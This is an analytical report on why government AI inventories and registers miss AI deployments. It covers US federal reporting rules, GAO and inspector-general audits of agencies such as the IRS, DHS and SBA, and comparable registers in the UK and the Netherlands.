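# Detecting AI deployments that inventories and disclosures miss

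## What an AI inventory counts and what it may leave out

An AI inventory is a list of the ways an organisation uses artificial intelligence. US federal agencies publish one every year, some other governments keep similar public registers, and companies draw up lists for their own managers. To compile an inventory, a central office asks the organisation's units, such as bureaus, hospitals and field offices, what AI they use and collects their replies. The inventory therefore leaves out any use that a unit did not know about, did not think of as AI, or preferred not to disclose. Detection means finding those missing uses from evidence that does not depend on the replies, such as network traffic, invoices and contracts.

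The US federal inventory dates from the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), in which President Trump told agencies to use their lists to check the AI they were already running against principles on lawfulness, safety and accountability. Within 120 days, they were to draw up plans to bring each application into line or retire it. They were also to share the lists with one another and publish them. The Environmental Protection Agency, in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, says it keeps a list to understand how AI is entering its own workforce. A system missing from the list is not checked against the principles, and outsiders have no entry to ask about.

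### Five reasons for an absence

A working AI system can be missing from a public list for five different reasons, and some of them are nobody's fault.

The simplest case is omission, where a unit should have entered a system in the inventory but someone forgot, misread the instructions or decided against it. The result is an undeclared deployment, meaning AI in use that should appear in an inventory or disclosure but does not.

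The rules allow agencies to leave withheld and excluded uses off the public inventory. An agency that withholds an entry still reports the system to its overseer but keeps it off the public website, while an agency that relies on an exclusion does not have to list the system anywhere. Neither use counts as undeclared, but a reader of the public inventory cannot tell either from a system the agency wrongly left out.

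Shadow AI is AI that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. A caseworker who pastes letters into a chatbot on a personal account is using shadow AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the federal AI inventory, set the current terms in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The guidance treats a use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized" to support the agency's work, and the "or" appears to include unauthorised use. On this reading, shadow AI that falls within the inventory's scope is undeclared, even if the office compiling the list could not have known about it.

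Embedded AI is an AI function inside a product that an agency bought for another purpose, whether it was there at purchase or the vendor added it in a later update. For example, a records office that bought its document software years ago may now have a summarising feature in it without having signed anything new. Federal agencies must report embedded AI too, with a short form for common office tools. Embedded AI that is not reported either way, and that no exclusion covers, is undeclared.

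Finally, a company that develops AI may run a model only inside its own organisation, to write code or do research. This is one kind of internal deployment, which also includes a developer's in-house use of models it has released. A federal inventory would not include such a model, because agencies list only the AI that they use or that others develop or buy for them. The model counts as undeclared only where a law or a commitment obliges the developer to disclose it.

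These reasons can overlap. A nurse who switches on an unapproved transcription feature in an approved video-call program is using AI that is both shadow and embedded. It counts as undeclared only if the rules in force required an entry. For US agencies, those rules have built up in four steps since 2020.

### The federal rules

Under the 2020 order, each agency had to list its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases every year, including planned ones. The White House left out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, independent regulatory agencies, and research and development. AI embedded in other systems generally counted, but AI inside "common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems" did not.

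Congress made the inventories a statutory requirement in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, a note in *Title 40* of the U.S. Code. OMB must require inventories of current and planned uses for five years, until about February 2028, while the executive order has no end date. Congress also encouraged a central public directory, partly for firms that want to sell to the government, and again exempted defence and intelligence. The Act's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" excludes common commercial products, much as the order did. But the inventory clause refers to "use cases" and does not use the defined term, and OMB holds that agencies cannot leave such products out entirely.

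The policy now in force is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), usually cited by its number, M-25-21. It requires every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community to inventory its AI use cases at least annually, submit the list to OMB and post a public version. Independent regulatory agencies are now included. No system is too simple to count as AI, so the policy covers even a small model that learns from data. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, including robotic process automation, which repeats fixed clerical steps. It also excludes an agency's examination of a company's AI tool to see whether the tool breaks the law, though it applies if the agency uses the same tool to investigate someone else.

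Under OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventory, agencies count use cases. The guidance defines a use case as the "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies therefore count purposes, not AI models or AI systems. Vought defines those separately, a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs and a system as the software or tool that operates with AI.

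Every use case has one of four stages. A pre-deployment use is still in development or acquisition, and a pilot is a limited test. A deployed use supports the agency's work. A retired use appeared in the previous year's list but has since stopped, and the agency must list it as retired for one year before dropping it. Where agencies gave the stage, nearly 60 percent of use cases were pilots or pre-deployment, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Because agencies compile the list annually, a tool that a unit adopts in February and abandons in October may never appear. It is not in use when the agency compiles the list, and it can't be listed as retired because it wasn't on the previous year's list.

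Agencies report each AI use either individually or in consolidated form. An individually reported use has its own row with up to 23 fields, plus nine on risk management if it is both deployed and high-impact. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Consolidated reporting exists because OMB considers it impracticable to describe every instance of off-the-shelf software. It offers a standard list of 20 common uses, including drafting documents, generating code, transcribing meetings, sorting email and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency certifies each of these once, no matter how many offices have it. A high-impact use always needs its own row, even when the tool is ordinary office software.

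Agencies report some uses in neither form. Besides the Defense Department and the intelligence community, OMB excludes AI that is a component of a national security system in any agency. It also excludes basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to build a particular application for the agency, the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals, or there is an approved agreement to move it into operations. Agencies in doubt should report a use. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also asked for metrics on uses that agencies did not have to list individually. OMB dropped that requirement for 2025, which removed an official measure of some of the uses that the lists leave out.

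An AI use case that an agency reports to OMB may still be left off the public website. Agencies may withhold a use case if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB forbids withholding a use case to avoid embarrassment, to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or because the public never deals with it directly. If an agency has waived a risk-management requirement for a withheld use case, it must still include that waiver in a published count. An agency with no AI must post a notice saying so.

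Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post them on their websites by 28 January 2026. FedScoop, a government technology news site, had obtained internal guidance from June 2025 with earlier deadlines, the first of which fell during the government shutdown. By early December 2026, no OMB guidance for the 2026 inventory appeared to be public. OMB may have circulated guidance internally, as it did the year before, but M-25-21 requires an annual inventory either way.

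The next AI inventories may have a different name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal agencies. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand for now. That could change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. OMB takes its definition of AI from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, so replacing that definition could change which systems the inventory covers. A keyword search of the new inventories may miss entries unless it uses both terms.

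### One chatbot, several counts

Suppose an agency with hospitals buys licences for one chatbot under a single contract. Office staff use it to draft letters, programmers to write code, and doctors to summarise clinical notes.

The most natural reading of the rules produces three entries, for drafting, coding and clinical notes. Drafting and coding each match a line on the consolidated list. Clinical notes have no line of their own and may well be high-impact, since Vought presumes that status for AI that serves as a principal basis for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. GovExec (2026) found that the Department of Veterans Affairs lists a similar use, "Summarization of Clinical Data," as high-impact.

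Another agency could reach a different answer in good faith. Its managers might argue that the doctor makes the decision and that the summary is only one of the things she reads. A use can be high-impact even with human oversight, but only if the AI's output is *a principal basis* for the decision, which is arguable here. In 2024 the test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that had lost their flag by 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. Once the flag is gone, someone may file the clinical notes as one more kind of first draft, so that the inventory covers the hospital use only in a line about office documents.

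| What the agency does | Consolidated lines | Individual rows |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies drafting and coding, and reports clinical notes separately | 2 | 1 |
| Does the same, but four hospitals each report their own notes project | 2 | 4 |
| Files clinical notes under first drafts of documents | 2 | 0 |
| Enters "staff chatbot" once, as a single use | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it to the office that bought the licences, which assumes the users will report | 0 | 0 |

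Every row describes the same chatbot and the same users. The zero in the bottom row is an omission, but a zero can also be lawful, for example if the chatbot runs inside a national security system.

The US International Trade Commission, a small agency, reported no individual use cases in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). Its consolidated list has eleven lines, nine of which name the same product, Microsoft's M365 Copilot, each with an estimate of 1 to 100 licences or users. The nine estimates add up to between 9 and 900 users, but the same dozen people could account for every line. A researcher who counted only individual entries would record the commission as having no AI. This mistake is easy to make because some agencies, including the EPA, post individual and consolidated entries in separate files.

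A count of use cases is an even worse guide to the models in use. An individual entry has no field for the model's name or version, or for the number of people who use it. If the vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot, the entry stays the same. One model can also run behind a dozen products from different vendors and account for a dozen entries.

Coverage, the share of in-scope deployments that a list contains, has no definite value until someone decides what counts as one deployment. Brookings reports that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail, so two honest agencies with identical software can publish lists of quite different lengths. The same problem affects searches for missing deployments, because a technical search finds software, accounts and connections, while an inventory lists purposes. An auditor who finds a chatbot on a hospital network still has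 to ask the staff what they use it for to tell whether the inventory has a gap.

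## What audits of US federal inventories found missing, and why

Federal auditors can read an agency's contracts and question its staff, so they are better placed than most outsiders to find AI that an inventory lacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Most large agencies also have an office of inspector general (OIG), an internal watchdog that reports to Congress and the agency's head. GAO and OIG reviews have found missing systems at several agencies, usually a few at a time. These reviews don't give a full count of the AI that any agency uses, so we don't know how many systems the inventories miss.

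### Tools that came with a contract

The most detailed review covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Its internal inventory listed 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had marked 65 of these as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, which left 61 for the public list. IRS policy required staff to enter all unclassified AI uses in the internal inventory, even those too sensitive to publish.

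GAO's auditors read IRS documents for signs of AI missing from the inventory, then interviewed the officials responsible. Every missing tool they describe came from a contractor. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI in its service, including biometric identification. The agency's Criminal Investigation unit had left out several contracted tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases.

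The IRS has since started adding two entries for ID.me, and the criminal investigators said they planned to submit seven more use cases. Those seven would lengthen the June 2025 list by almost 6 percent. That figure is a minimum for what the list omitted, because GAO collected examples and did not search the whole agency. About 80 percent of the listed use cases involved some contracting, yet by May 2025 the procurement office had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI. One procurement official said the agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine.

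Those documents are hard to search. Procurement officials told GAO that a contract usually specifies the result the agency wants and may never mention the technology. Still, an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The searchers had used terms from OMB's guidance but had not asked the IRS's AI team for others. The IRS also had contract-management software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts. It had listed that feature in its AI inventory, but the procurement office had no plans for a review.

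If other agencies miss contracted tools as the IRS did, their inventories overstate the share of AI uses developed in-house. *AI in Action*, the Federal CIO Council's summary of the 2024 inventory, reports that agencies developed about half of their listed uses in-house.

In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, pointed to a pilot missing from the agency's inventory that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Federal contracting records call the contract "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp," so an outsider could have found it by searching them. It is less clear whether it belonged in the 2025 inventory, because the SBA signed the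 contract after OMB's December deadline for submissions but two months before publishing its inventory.

That March 2026 inventory was the first the SBA had published, although the agency had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that GAO learned of earlier uses from an internal 2024 list of 21 entries, which the SBA provided. Officials said that by March 2025 they had shut down or paused each of the 21 uses, or had never deployed it. Even if that is true, an inventory should also include planned and recently retired uses. For several years the SBA had no public list, so readers could not tell whether it had no AI or had not reported any.

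### Lists that nobody could verify

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) listed 82 operational use cases in its 2024 AI inventory. In May 2026, the USDA inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* concluded that nobody could verify that the list was complete and accurate, because the department relied solely on an annual request for owners of AI projects to report their own uses. The inspectors did not name a missing system, but they warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and leave managers unaware of shadow AI.

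The same inspection shows that USDA's security records were too incomplete to check the inventory against. USDA requires a senior official to authorise every IT system before it operates, and the department keeps the paperwork in a central security database. For 73 of the 82 AI uses, the inspectors found no prior authorisation and no record in the database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. Ordinarily, an auditor could compare the inventory with the security database and ask about any AI that appeared only in the database. That comparison would have been nearly useless at USDA because the database lacked most of the AI the department already knew about.

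USDA agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase and to confirm each time that the AI use is in the inventory. It expected to finish these changes by the end of June 2026. The checklist should catch new products, but it won't catch free chatbots or features added in updates, because neither involves a purchase.

GAO's earlier reviews also relied largely on what agencies had already written down. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared major civilian agencies' inventories with the official instructions. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of them gave comprehensive information for every entry, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing life-cycle stage. This method can find missing information in existing entries, but not systems that agencies never listed.

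Two of the inventories also contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list, and officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them but acknowledged that it did not check whether each one was AI. The IRS has also deleted entries that staff had mislabelled.

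An inventory can list systems that aren't AI and omit systems that are, and these errors can cancel out in the published total. For example, an inventory with 100 entries might include five ordinary databases and omit five real AI systems, and its total would still be correct. Changes in the rules make this problem worse. IRS officials called the definition of AI a moving target, and GAO notes that government guidance required agencies to list every regression model, a standard statistical technique, in 2023 but not in 2024. The same model could be listed one year and dropped the next without any change in its use.

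Agencies can also undercount the AI uses they disclose by combining several into one entry. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select returns for enforcement audits. The IRS listed all three uses under one entry. GAO thought they should be separate, partly because each setting carries its own risks, while IRS officials said the uses shared a similar goal. They also disagreed about whether to split an entry that covered both a tool for translating computer code and a chatbot for asking questions about the code.

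In October 2024, Homeland Security responded to that year's review by writing guidance that puts an inventory manager in each of its component agencies. The manager must consult technical staff about each use and decide whether it belongs in the inventory. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation. This check should remove false entries, but a manager will probably learn of a missing tool only if somebody mentions it.

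### Homeland Security's internal and public counts

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has drawn more scrutiny than most departments, largely because of how its agencies use AI in immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the department's public inventory listed 23. The figure of 42 comes from records that three advocacy groups obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of how little the public can see.

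The records also covered Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had about 75 AI systems, 62 of them active. Its public page now lists roughly 60, so excluding inactive systems removes most of the apparent gap, although the two counts come from different years. Mackler gives no such breakdown for ICE. Some of the 19 unlisted ICE tools may have been inactive, and the rules may have let the agency withhold others.

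Other agencies have similar gaps, some wider than ICE's. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) January inventory listed 50 AI uses, but in August 2026 the bureau's chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

| Agency | Internal count | Public count | Public as share of internal | A possible lawful explanation |
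|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, December 2024 | 107 | 49 | 46% | Sensitive uses and exempt research |
| ICE, May 2024 | about 42 | 23 | 55% | Unknown; some tools may have been inactive or sensitive |
| FBI, 2026 | 139 (August) | 50 (January) | 36% | Approvals since January; sensitive uses |

The IRS published a smaller share of its internal list than ICE did, but it could cite a permitted category for what it withheld. The FBI said its additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, and an approved use may not yet be running. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of whether an agency broke the rules, and an auditor has to ask why each unlisted tool was left out.

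A DHS inspector general audit published in early 2025 identified 66 AI uses missing from the department's public inventory, according to press accounts, which differ in how they describe the finding. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department had "initially omitted" the uses and that they included facial recognition at ICE. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the 66 were on the department's internal inventory and that DHS had excluded them from public reporting without formal justification.

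If the second account is right, someone at DHS had already recorded these systems and the failure came at publication, so a better search for AI would not have helped.

The audit also found that DHS had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data it reported, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. One of the audit's 20 recommendations was that the component agencies actually use the department's process for tracking AI. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that DHS agreed with all 20.

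In December 2024, DHS (2024) published a fuller inventory under new OMB guidance that required more disclosure. In January 2026, DHS listed 238 uses. ICE had nearly doubled its entries since July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). These totals don't show how much of the increase was new AI and how much was existing AI that ICE had not previously reported.

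### Listed, with the wrong status

DHS revised its January inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline for bringing high-impact uses up to standard. In January, ICE had listed a translation tool that it uses in immigration interviews as pre-deployment. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the revised entry lists the tool as deployed, with a start date of June 2025.

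The tool was on the January list, but its entry would have led readers to believe that no immigrant had yet been interviewed through it. The label also affected what ICE had to do, because OMB's minimum safeguards, which include testing, monitoring and a way to appeal, apply to a high-impact use once it is deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the new entry a good disclosure but said that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not." The dates prove that the January status was wrong, but they don't show why.

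Other changes reduced what the public could see. ICE moved a licence-plate reader from deployed back to pilot, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the information on the reader's safeguards. CBP stopped classifying an identity-checking tool for travellers as high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the risk-management answers it had already published. The Transportation Security Administration's AskTSA, which sorted customers' questions for human agents, no longer appeared on the list. It had been in use since December 2024, so if the agency had stopped using it, the list should have shown it as retired.

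In the revision, the same security agency also raised another tool to high-impact and filled in its safeguards. DHS explained that it had lowered a visa database's classification because officers use it as an advanced search function and do not base decisions mainly on its output. Readers can question that explanation, but CBP gave them nothing comparable for its traveller tool.

In January, 49 of the 238 AI uses in the DHS inventory had the label "presumed high-impact but determined not," according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026). That is nearly as many as the just over 50 uses that DHS classifies as high-impact. The 49 include ELITE, a tool that pulls addresses from records such as warrants so that ICE officers can find people. DHS says officers review each lead before they act.

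In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. GAO had asked DHS for this in 2023 and still found gaps in March 2024, so the new finding was probably its answer to that earlier request. GAO checked whether the information was present, but did not assess whether the tools were accurate or whether others were missing. Even completed fields can contain little information. For example, the safeguard fields for the licence-plate reader had all read "in-progress."

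Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they also contend that the inventory's entries give too little detail for the public to judge the risks of particular systems.

When asked on the inventory form whether the agency monitors Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate. ICE added that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. An auditor checking for required fields could mark this one complete, even though someone the app had wrongly identified would learn almost nothing from the answer.

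One-line inventory entries can also make a system look worse than it is because they leave out its history. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that some alarming uses are old. Prisons, for example, have used statistical methods to assign security levels for decades, though the systems have often been biased and ineffective.

### What the 2025 total measures

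Agencies across the government reported 3,611 individual use cases for 2025. There are two different totals for 2024, so the increase is either 69 percent (from 2,133) or 105 percent (from 1,757).

PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the larger 2024 total, for 41 agencies, and credits it to FedScoop. Brookings counted 351 uses that affected rights or safety, or 16.5 percent of the 2024 list. That implies a total of about 2,130, so Brookings evidently used the same total or one very close to it. The smaller total most likely comes from an earlier version of the government-wide list, before OMB had added entries from agencies that reported late, but an official explanation is hard to find.

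If that is what happened, the 2024 total grew by 376 uses without any agency adopting new AI. The 69 percent figure would then be the better measure of growth, since it compares two fuller lists. It still includes both newly adopted uses and existing ones reported for the first time. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, and Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer instructions from OMB.

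Smaller groups of agencies showed similar jumps. The number of reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Interior Department's list grew from 38 to 180, according to its inspector general's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025).

The IRS is the only agency for which growth in AI use can be roughly separated from late reporting of existing projects, because GAO compared the date each project began with the date it entered the inventory. The IRS listed ten uses in August 2022, but GAO later found 43 others that had begun before then and did not appear until 2023 or later. The first list therefore covered about a fifth of the 53 AI projects from that period that the IRS has since acknowledged. The inventory grew more than twelvefold by June 2025, but counting from 53 projects instead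 of ten, the agency's AI use grew about 2.4 times.

This calculation is rough because the ten uses came from a public list, and the IRS could lawfully have kept some of the 43 off it. Others may have fallen outside the rules in force at the time, and a project counts from the day managers approve resources for it, which can be long before anyone uses it. But even if only half of the 43 belonged on the 2022 list, the IRS left off about twice as many uses as it reported. The same correction shouldn't be applied to the whole government, because nobody has published comparable dates for the other agencies.

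The total also leaves out AI that the rules let agencies withhold. The Justice Department said its 315-entry inventory was incomplete because the law limits what information it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Brookings says the inventories also do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team the Trump administration set up in 2025.

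### Why agencies miss their own AI

Poor instructions explain much of what GAO found missing from the IRS inventory. The agency's 2025 policy covered all unclassified AI but did not explicitly mention contracts or law enforcement, and neither did the messages asking staff for new entries or the presentations about the rules. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had a process for governing AI, but not that it applied to tools they had bought. Criminal investigators also blamed OMB's 2024 instructions, which they had found unclear on commercial products, but said the 2025 version was better.

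This problem would take little effort to fix, and the IRS began in February 2026 with a policy that covers contractors and sensitive uses in more detail. GAO still wanted the agency to mention this coverage in its messages to staff. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify every existing contract that involves AI, but GAO listed all eight as open, with an update due in the fall of 2026.

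Some officials did not know that ID.me used AI, so better instructions would not have helped them. The FBI has the same problem. It told the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) that vendors may build AI into a product in ways the buyer cannot verify without technical details that the bureau doesn't usually get. An official acting in good faith can therefore leave embedded AI off a form unless the vendor discloses it or somebody tests the product.

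Staff departures have weakened the checks that did exist. The IRS team that maintains the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, in early 2025. It suspended its reviews of individual entries, which had required meetings with the people who ran each system. By May it was accepting entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The team said it preferred partial entries to none. With so few people, that was probably the right choice, since an auditor can follow up on a name but not on a missing entry. But the quality of the inventory suffered. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit.

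When staff leave, agencies also lose the people who know whether a system is still running. IRS officials said that colleagues who worked on AI had left at short notice, and that the remaining staff could struggle to tell which projects were active, paused or cancelled. The SBA had several chief information officers in early 2025. The person who eventually took the post also became chief AI officer, and the agency had paused its listed uses partly to let the new leadership reconsider its priorities.

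Some entries were late. Besides the 43 older projects, the IRS added 27 uses several months after they began and another 11 after a year or more. One of the slowest to be added was a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems. Work on it began in November 2022, but it wasn't in the inventory until June 2025. An agency that collects entries once a year will always be somewhat behind, but a delay of two and a half years means that several requests for information did not identify the tool.

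Agencies also have reasons to leave a use out or play it down. They must test a deployed high-impact use, assess its impact, keep monitoring it and provide an appeal process, and OMB told them to stop any such use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. An agency can avoid these requirements by deciding that the output is not a principal basis for a decision. SBA managers said the loan-fraud pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

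Despite these incentives, agencies moved eight uses up to high-impact between 2024 and 2025, compared with 32 that they moved down, according to Brookings. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that an October 2026 directive lets DHS's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even for prohibited uses. This may ease the pressure to reclassify uses at DHS, but only because officials have less need to argue that a safeguard doesn't apply if it can be waived.

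An incentive to omit AI uses does not prove concealment. An auditor would need evidence that an official knew a use belonged on the list and kept it off without a lawful reason. The evidence of error is much stronger. IRS officials did not know about ID.me's AI, misunderstood which tools the rules covered, and worked from messages that left out contracts. The non-AI entries also suggest error, because an agency gains nothing by declaring a system it didn't have to declare.

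A few omissions fall between oversight and evasion. IRS criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left some uses out because an entry would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. That would have been deliberate, but GAO thought it unnecessary because the unit could have put a brief description in the main inventory and kept the details in a separate one. Someone also had to delete CBP's erased answers, though the change of status may have been honest. A written reason for each of the 66 uses DHS excluded would have shown whether the department was following the rules or avoiding them, but according to EconoTimes, it had no formal justification for any of them.

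## How complete the AI registers of other governments are

Other governments' public AI registers have gaps too, but the size of those gaps is hard to measure. A register lists only what agencies chose to enter, so estimating how much is missing requires a separate count. Auditors, researchers or journalists have tried this in the UK, the Netherlands, Canada and California. None of them counted quite the same things as the register, so dividing one figure by the other does not give the register's coverage.

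### The UK's transparency records

The UK has no public inventory of all the AI its government uses. The nearest equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that a public body fills in to describe one algorithmic tool. The government introduced it as a voluntary scheme in November 2021, and by March 2024 the public repository held seven records, according to Computer Weekly.

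That month the government began making the standard mandatory for its departments, in phases. The number of published records rose to 33 by January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by MPs who examine public spending. It reached 59 by May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Public bodies published nearly four records a month in the 14 months after the mandate began, up from about one every four months before it.

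The mandate covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. A chatbot that civil servants use to summarise their own meetings would normally fall outside it. A tool doesn't have to be AI to qualify, and the published records include the supercomputer behind the Met Office's weather forecasts and a system that issues energy rebates automatically. As with the US inventories, each organisation decides which of its own tools qualify.

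The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, made the first independent count. It surveyed government bodies for its report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found 74 AI use cases, according to Elsewhen's *Generative AI Maturity in the Public Sector*. The seven ATRS records of March 2024 were less than a tenth of that number.

But the survey included internal uses, which the standard did not cover, so the register should not be expected to list all 74. The survey also undercounts government AI as a whole, because the auditors left out simple automation, AI embedded in other products by default, and ad hoc use by staff.

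In the same survey, only eight of 32 organisations told the NAO that they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reports. These answers were self-reported, and officials have little reason to understate compliance.

The 59 later records aren't comparable with the 74 use cases, so they don't show that the UK had nearly caught up. The 59 include tools that aren't AI and records from local councils, and the survey is more than a year older. According to the Public Accounts Committee, 70 percent of the bodies surveyed were piloting or planning AI at the time, so the number in use has probably grown a good deal since.

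The committee concluded that too few departments were reporting openly on algorithms that assist their decisions. It asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the standard, to write within six months about departments' compliance. It also doubted whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of government.

DSIT's main way of getting teams to publish records is to make funding conditional on it. Ian Murray, a minister there, said in February 2026 that the standard is government policy, not law, but that a team seeking funds for a tool within its scope must first commit to publishing a record. His answer appears in *Government Departments* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. This check should work well for new projects with their own budgets. It will probably miss tools that a department already pays for or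 that cost nothing, and a team may still fail to publish a record after committing to do so.

In the same answer, Murray said that no "single mandated reporting mechanism" counts every AI tool in use across government. Eleven days earlier, an MP had asked whether DSIT kept or planned a register of AI systems across government, and Murray had pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament. An MP who wants to know about AI outside the standard's scope therefore has to ask the departments.

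In November 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked departments whether they used any open-weight AI model (one whose files anyone can download) from a developer based in China. The reply in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) was an unqualified no. In UK Parliament's *China* (2026), the Foreign Office said only that it does not make such generative models "available to staff on our cloud platforms." That does not rule out a supplier running one inside its own product, or a copy on someone's laptop. Neither department explained how it had checked.

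Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, learned from a freedom of information request that the ministry has no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Even full compliance with the ATRS might not reveal it, since drafting a document is neither a decision about a member of the public nor a conversation with one.

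Contract records suggest that the UK's public sector buys far more AI than the register contains. Public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals without competition since July 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). The campaign group used data from Sell to State, which tracks public procurement. The figure excludes competitively awarded contracts but includes deals signed by councils and other bodies that the ATRS mandate may not cover. One contract can also cover several tools, or none that affects the public. The data is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for unregistered tools than for estimating how many the register misses.

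### The Dutch auditors' 433 systems

The Dutch government set up a public Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms helped to wrongly flag thousands of people as possible fraudsters. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* compared the register with the auditors' own count. Seventy government organisations told the Court they were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which only 5 percent, or about 22, were in the register.

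The auditors asked all 70 organisations for an inventory and interviewed 11 of them in depth, according to a presentation published by eu-LISA (2024), an EU agency that runs large databases for police and border authorities. Their count therefore also relied on what organisations reported about themselves. It was probably more complete because a national auditor with special legal powers asked each organisation directly, but it would still miss any system an organisation didn't know it had.

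The 5 percent figure understates how complete the register was, because the 433 systems include 167 experiments and an unstated number of abandoned systems. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) puts the number in regular use at 120. Even if every registered system was among those 120, the register held only about 18 percent of them.

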